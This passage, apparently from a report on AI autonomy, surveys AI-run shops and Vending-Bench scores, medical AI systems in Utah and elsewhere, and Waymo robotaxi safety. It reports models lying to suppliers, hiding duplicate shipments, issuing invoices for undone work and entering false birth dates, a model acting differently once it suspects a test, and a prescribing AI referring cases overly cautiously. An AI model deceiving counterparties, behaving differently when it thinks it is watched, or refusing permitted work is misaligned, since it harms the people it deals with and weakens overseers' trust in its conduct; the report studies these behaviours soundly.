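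An ordinary office would have put far less pressure on the machine than journalists who wanted a free PlayStation, so the trial is a poor guide to how often such a shop would fail. It is more useful for showing how one would fail, since a real fraudster could use the same forgeries and would have a stronger motive than the journalists did.

### A simulated year of sales

It's unclear from a single shop how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in overlapping steps and doesn't report on a shop that combined the old model with the new tools. Anthropic thinks the checking procedure was among the most effective changes.

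The simulation separates the two better, because every model gets the same tools and rules. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. The figures below are rounded averages of five or six runs, and some come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

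| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The two Grok scores show that a better model can make a very large difference by itself. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so there is still room to improve. Newer models don't always earn more, either. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, though the gap could be partly luck, because there were so few runs and the older model's score has a margin of error of about $2,000. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly.

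Some newer models have the opposite fault from Claudius. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last one had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so ignorance doesn't explain these cases. More common sense wouldn't prevent this behavior and might make the lies more convincing. But dishonesty wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra came first and never lied.

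Another weakness of a simulation is that a model may recognise it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which finished twelfth, remembered the paper describing the test. It suspected that suppliers' bankruptcies and customers' complaints had been staged, and it placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, but its score reflects how it acts when it thinks it is being tested, and it might run a real shop differently.

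### Real businesses in 2026

Several groups have since given models real money. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described giving each of seven agents $300 and a computer for 72 hours. The agents earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided them. Another agent chose to sleep for over 40 hours.

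Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* used newer models and stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
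| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, turned customers away because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally, and asked for human help 21 times. Neon finished tasks that the others referred to a person, but twice typed made-up birth dates into sign-up forms. Fable refused to enter a false date and made nearly all the sales, though it spent more on advertising than those sales brought in. Three days is very little time for a new business to earn back its advertising spending, so the systems' behaviour is more informative than their losses.

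Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with human staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff told Mona this, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones kept spoiling. These are failures of common sense by almost any definition, but they did little harm because the baristas saw the deliveries and put the oddest items on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

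Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, has managed a San Francisco shop called Andon Market since April. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon in September. By then, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk calls Luna a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off, but he sometimes ignores its instructions to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs, so the company's own stories call for some caution.

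Most of Luna's decisions risk only Andon Labs' money. The stakes were higher in August, when it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

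## Medical systems that predict, diagnose and prescribe

When an AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, the baristas saw the mistake as soon as the eggs arrived. Medical mistakes are often harder to see, because patients get worse for many reasons and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done with a different treatment. In the 1990s, this difficulty hid a dangerous fault in models that accurately predicted pneumonia deaths.

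### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about a patient, scored 0.77.

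The researchers also trained a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the network, but one night it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, yet they thought the rule probably described a true pattern. An accurate prediction could have become a dangerous rule in this way:

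1. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care.
2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.
3. The program learned from the records that patients with asthma tended to survive, which was true.
4. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would send people with asthma home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

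Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care, that 25% would die without it, and that 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts a 5% death rate for asthma patients, well below the rate for other patients. If a hospital sends 1,000 asthma patients home because of that prediction, 250 die instead of 50.

The model predicts what happens to patients who get the usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen if it withheld that care. More test data from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in that data also went to intensive care. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that the uncorrected model works well for a health insurer, which only wants to predict patients' outcomes. The model needs to be corrected before anyone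 uses it to choose a treatment.

Asthma is common, and the model had learned from many patients who had it, so this isn't quite the brittleness that worried Brachman and Levesque. The problem was that putting the model in charge of admissions would have changed the conditions that made its predictions true. Still, someone with common sense would at least have wondered why a lung disease would protect people from a lung infection.

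### Choosing a model that doctors could read

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern about asthma, and they knew several ways to remove it. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually intensive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because its weight for asthma was a single number that the researchers could see and change.

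Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that a readable model could also be accurate. Theirs has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts that probability to a scale on which separate contributions can be added. Each fⱼ is the contribution of one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. A doctor can view each function as a graph. The researchers trained the model on part of a set of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. It scored 0.857 on the rest, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

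The graph for asthma again wrongly showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. The model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients may get earlier treatment and more of it.

In this case, people used their common sense once, before the model influenced any patient's care, and one correction would have protected every later patient with asthma. That takes much less effort than reviewing each decision. But it works only if the fault looks odd to the person checking the model, who would probably miss a false pattern that sounds medically plausible. Doctors also couldn't check a large language model this way, because it has no short list of graphs for them to read.

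### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. A machine that checks for the damage in a family doctor's office may therefore examine patients who would otherwise go unexamined.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the IDx-DR system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had a known history of retinal disease. The clinics' own staff photographed the patients' eyes after about four hours of training, and the system decided whether each patient had more than mild disease. For comparison, expert photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin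 graded them. The researchers could fully analyse the results for 819 people.

| IDx-DR's result | Disease, according to the specialists | No disease, or only mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

The system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people who did not have it, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra people at higher risk, and its main figures, after statistical adjustment, were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set beforehand. Partly on the basis of these results, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system. It was the first authorised in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

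Judging by the specialists' photographs, one of the 25 people the system missed had sight-threatening disease. The system caught the other 37 people with disease that serious. Someone with a negative result should come back in a year, so there is usually another chance to catch a missed case. A false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye doctor, who can correct the mistake before any treatment.

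The task also has clear limits. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, and a receptionist could check these criteria. Before giving a diagnosis, the system checks whether the photographs are good enough, so it can detect when poor images make a case unsuitable. It rejected the photographs of 33 people, ten of whom turned out to have the disease. The system did not need common sense because clinic staff and the image check kept most unsuitable cases away from it.

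They can't keep out a patient who has a second disease. Six people whom IDx-DR didn't flag had a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma, and 13 had changes that can indicate another disease of the retina. An eye doctor looking for diabetic damage might well have noticed these. The trial wasn't designed to measure such cases, but they show why a clinic shouldn't tell a patient with a clear result that their eyes are healthy.

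Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The specialists in those studies didn't review the machine's photographs, so the figures don't show how well a human check would work, but they do make it doubtful that an ordinary human examination would be safer. Laboratory results would also have been a poor guide. A nearly identical version of the system detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test, partly because the graders saw only the images that the system saw.

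Some of the people who ran the trial worked for IDx, the system's maker. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker also accepts legal liability for the diagnoses, which gives it a reason to want an honest estimate of its errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports a randomised trial in which a system of this kind raised the screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. The same paper notes that the system loses continual feedback from clinicians when they are taken out of the process.

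### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies apply for temporary exemptions from state law to try out AI. In January 2026, it allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medications, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment, change a dose or supply controlled substances.

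Patients first show that they are in Utah and prove their identity. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a chatbot then asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

Like errors, delays can harm patients, because someone who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. He has an obvious interest in these figures, but blocking an appropriate renewal does carry a real risk of harm.

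Seven months into Utah's AI prescribing pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to doctors, who called 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

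Fierce Healthcare adds that when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. A second opinion could only raise this figure, because one approval was enough. In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, Utah's AI office told the state's medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, though the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

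The doctors judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about something important, the doctor might not know about it either, and the two could agree on a bad decision. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether to require the chatbot to have access to the patient's health record. The office later listed better use of records among its improvements to the pilot.

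In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it was agreed. Their chair, Alan Smith, gave his own reasons in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The pilot's list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and Smith often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board that a refill request can be a chance to notice that someone is getting worse. A chatbot can ask about symptoms, but it can't take a patient's blood pressure or see that they look pale.

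Other doctors are less worried. Lance Downing of Stanford told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he didn't think renewal was "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". An update on the state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* partly supports him. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But outside testers found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, since it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

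### New prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot is the first of its kind. An adult with acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles with a phone. The system then chooses from pre-approved treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) notes that the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

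*Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's account of how the human role shrinks in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

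To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. These requirements are close to Dennett's principle that authority should follow proven competence. Nolla's agreement with the state (2026) also bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm caused by its AI's output.

The samples are small for the decisions that depend on them. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, a common rule of thumb implies only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, because doctors know from decades of experience that serious harm is rare, but the same result would be much weaker evidence for the safety of a blood thinner.

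Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would contain, on average, one of the ten mistakes. Nolla's rule that a physician must see every case with a side effect is probably more useful, because it directs attention to the patients most likely to need it.

### Doctors with an AI adviser

Both Utah pilots rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, at least at first. Experiments with language models give some idea of how well doctors do this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with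 GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The doctors had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, yet they gained almost nothing from it. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model when it worked alone but gave the doctors no training in using it. Someone had also already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, which might be the work where a doctor's common sense helps most.

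Doctors did better in a second trial. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, for instance which test or treatment to choose next. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The doctors did not clearly improve on the model in either trial, and a meta-analysis across many fields found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better partner alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors would probably find it even harder to improve on a current model's answers to written cases.

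These averages don't show what happens when the model is wrong, which is when a human in the loop is supposed to help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%.

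The doctors who received bad advice were free to ignore it and knew enough medicine to do better, but training didn't protect them from automation bias. The trial didn't measure how often doctors would catch real errors in a clinic, where errors are rarer and the patient is in the room. But it is evidence against the assumption that a qualified person will usually notice a mistaken recommendation, and hours of boredom can't explain the doctors' mistakes here.

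### Endoscopists after months with AI

Dennett wanted people who delegate to machines to keep up their own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for skill loss at four centres in Poland, which had introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas (bowel growths that can turn into cancer) on the endoscopist's screen. Endoscopists still did some examinations without the system, and the study compared these with examinations from the three months before it was introduced.

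| Examinations | Number | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is large for such a short time, and these were experienced endoscopists. Skill loss would explain the fall if they had come to rely on the system to show them where to look and then searched less carefully without it.

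Other changes between the two periods could also explain the result, because the researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or avoid it. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier endoscopists may have found less. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, which lost skill alone does not easily explain. The study justifies running a randomised trial, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole fall of six percentage points.

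If the effect is real, even a fraction of it matters for autonomy, because a plan in which the machine handles routine cases and refers the hard ones to a doctor depends on the doctor staying good at the hard ones. Doctors learn to recognise unusual cases partly by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones. A clinic that hands all its ordinary cases to the machine may need to return some to its doctors for practice, even if the machine would handle them better.

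### Bounded tasks and checks on outcomes

The medical systems differ less in how much they understand than in how well people can limit and check what they do.

| System | Limits of the task | When a case doesn't fit | Check on its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | One prediction, which doctors would have used for a different question | Gives a risk score anyway | Deaths among patients who got the old treatment |
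| IDx-DR | One disease, in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of it | Rejects poor photographs, but may miss other diseases | Better images, graded by outside specialists |
| Doctronic | Renewals from a fixed list of drugs | Refers the patient to a doctor, often too cautiously | Agreement with the company's own doctors |
| Nolla | Skin treatments for adults whose acne isn't severe | Offers no treatment outside the approved set | Agreement with physicians, and reports of side effects |

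The case for acting alone is strongest for IDx-DR. Its task is narrow, clinics know its main kinds of error, and specialists with better information checked its answers. Nolla's task is similarly narrow, and a patient can see in a mirror whether the treatment is working. Doctronic's task is broader than it looks, because the state can fix the list of drugs but can't limit what may happen to a patient between prescriptions. Brachman and Levesque's worry therefore applies much more to Doctronic than to IDx-DR, and it makes sense to remove riskier drugs from the list, as Utah has begun to do.

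A check on outcomes also has to measure what happens once the system is making the decisions. The pneumonia researchers had excellent data on outcomes, including every death, but doctors had decided how to treat all of those patients. Comparing an AI's decisions with its reviewers' decisions won't reveal a mistake that both make. For blood thinners, Utah could randomly assign willing patients to renew through the AI or through a doctor, and count strokes and serious bleeding in each group. These events are rare enough that the comparison would need many thousands of patients.

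## Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already have a long record of outcomes, whereas nobody yet knows whether patients do better or worse when an AI renews their prescriptions. American companies must report the taxis' crashes to the federal government, and the largest operator, Waymo, has driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. Its cars crash much less often, but they have also driven past stopped school buses and held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The people employed to help the cars contributed to both problems.

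### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company publishes percentages and differences, which readers can use to calculate approximate counts.

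| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo's counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from a calculation with three steps:

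1. Researchers take police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the number of miles.
2. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.
3. For injury crashes, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags.

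In the first step, the researchers count vehicles rather than crashes because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes by the miles that all vehicles drove would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to hurt, but that probably explains little of the gap, since a car's airbags open whether or not anyone is in it, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo knows of no public data that would allow one.

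Waymo produced these figures, and its researchers developed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people. Critics want more independent evaluations. According to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, they also object that the cars use only streets Waymo has already mapped, and that serious crashes are too rare to provide a large sample.

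Chance is unlikely to explain Waymo's low number of serious crashes. Three crashes are consistent with an underlying figure of about one to nine, and even nine would be 85% below the benchmark of 58. Waymo has not driven far enough for deaths to be compared separately. The company's control of the analysis is a reasonable worry, but outsiders can download the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. The benchmark for injuries would have to be more than five times too high to cancel Waymo's advantage, and the adjustments are unlikely to be that wrong.

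Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in front-to-rear crashes. It had 88 such crashes with injuries, about half the 169 that human drivers would have had. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the figures were 15 and 404. A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it to would mostly cause front-to-rear crashes, so the smaller advantage may be one effect of unusual behaviour.

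The record supports letting these cars drive in these cities, but it provides much less evidence about rare events or harm that doesn't come from a collision.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

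During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times in the affected area, according to company data that The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March. Just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo's cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

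City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

This resembles the example of the car at the stuck red light, but the real cars coped better. They recognised that the signals were out, had a sensible rule for it, and usually followed it without trouble. But they apparently couldn't apply what they had concluded at one junction to the next. A human driver who has passed three dark signals assumes that the power is out and doesn't need anyone to confirm the fourth. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross more decisively.

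The human check was therefore part of the cause. Waymo had introduced it as a precaution when it had few cars, and it had worked in smaller blackouts. But such a check can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 workers each answer one request a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 80 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. The stopped cars then block other cars, which may also need help.

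The formula for when a check is worthwhile treats the burden of a check as fixed. During the blackout, that burden rose for every car at once, on the day when the cars requested checks most often. An office that sends odd invoices to a clerk would have the same problem if a change at its bank made every invoice look odd on the same morning.

The safety researcher Phil Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), blamed Waymo's management of its operations more than the software in the cars. There is some evidence for that, and it concerns decisions made by people with common sense. Waymo's staff told the hearing that they had let passengers finish their trips before suspending the service, and the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic.

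Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more autonomy, so they now need confirmation less often. That should help in the next blackout but not necessarily in an earthquake or a flood. A more general remedy is to make sure a car can wait somewhere it won't cause harm. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify for SAE's Level 4. It may belong at Level 3, where a system can still need a human to take over. He also points out that if the blackout had cut off wireless communication, the cars couldn't have received any advice.

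### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, other drivers have to stop, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

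The fault came from the combination of two pieces of software, each reasonable on its own. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it moved on to let the bus through.

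This is the sort of error Brachman and Levesque have in mind. Any driver who knows what a school bus is for understands that when its stop arm is out, the bus is staying put and other vehicles should too. The car's software had a rule for stopping and a rule for clearing the way but applied the wrong one. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the Austin school district described a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

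Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the school district told regulators of five more incidents in November, after the update.

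On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't issue rules.)

1. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.
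2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had acted correctly before it sent the worker a question, and would have continued to do so if the worker had answered correctly or if there had been no worker and it had waited. The case therefore counts against the premise that a human overseer would notice what a machine misses. As in the collision over Überlingen, the human's advice made things worse. Waymo says its cars can reject a worker's advice, but this one didn't, even though its cameras had presumably prompted its question about signals.

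The car also arguably lacked common sense. A person who saw a school bus with its stop arm out would not have needed to ask, and would have questioned the answer. Human drivers did poorly too, since they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning.

### Whether the fix worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a recall had solved the problem of school bus safety violations. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Schools have documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has received no school bus citation since March.

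Waymo was wrong to think the problem solved, since most of the incidents happened after the fix. The fix may still have made a difference, because the faulty update had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo replaced it, and the period since then is much longer. The January case was also caused by a human's mistake, which no correction to the rule about blocking buses would have prevented.

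It is hard to say whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses, because rough estimates disagree. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. Another estimate suggests the opposite. A survey cited in School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* puts illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so there are about 12 violations per million miles. Waymo's 19 violations in Austin, over all 21 million miles its cars drove there, come to about one per million.

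Neither estimate is very reliable. The survey is meant to count every violation, while Austin's figure includes only those that someone recorded, and Waymo's cars drove most of their miles there far from any loading school bus. A useful comparison would divide violations by the number of times a driver meets a stopped school bus. Waymo could count those encounters from its cars' recordings, and cameras on the buses could be used to count them for other drivers.

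Robotaxis have had difficulty with construction zones as well as school buses. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that a recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past closed ramps into construction sites. By August Waymo was putting cars in 15 cities, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes them as continually meeting situations that they have "no script to handle". These cases illustrate the third premise of the argument for withholding autonomy, that the open world produces unfamiliar situations, and expansion into new cities will continue to produce them.

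### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two earlier accidents did far more harm. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 kept changing its classification of her, partly because its software made no allowance for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk and so never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake if the car didn't, was looking at a phone.

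Any driver knows that people sometimes cross where they shouldn't. Uber's engineers knew this too, but their software didn't account for it, and they relied on a person to step in when needed. That person had to stay alert through many hours in which nothing happened, so the system had a human on the loop in name only.

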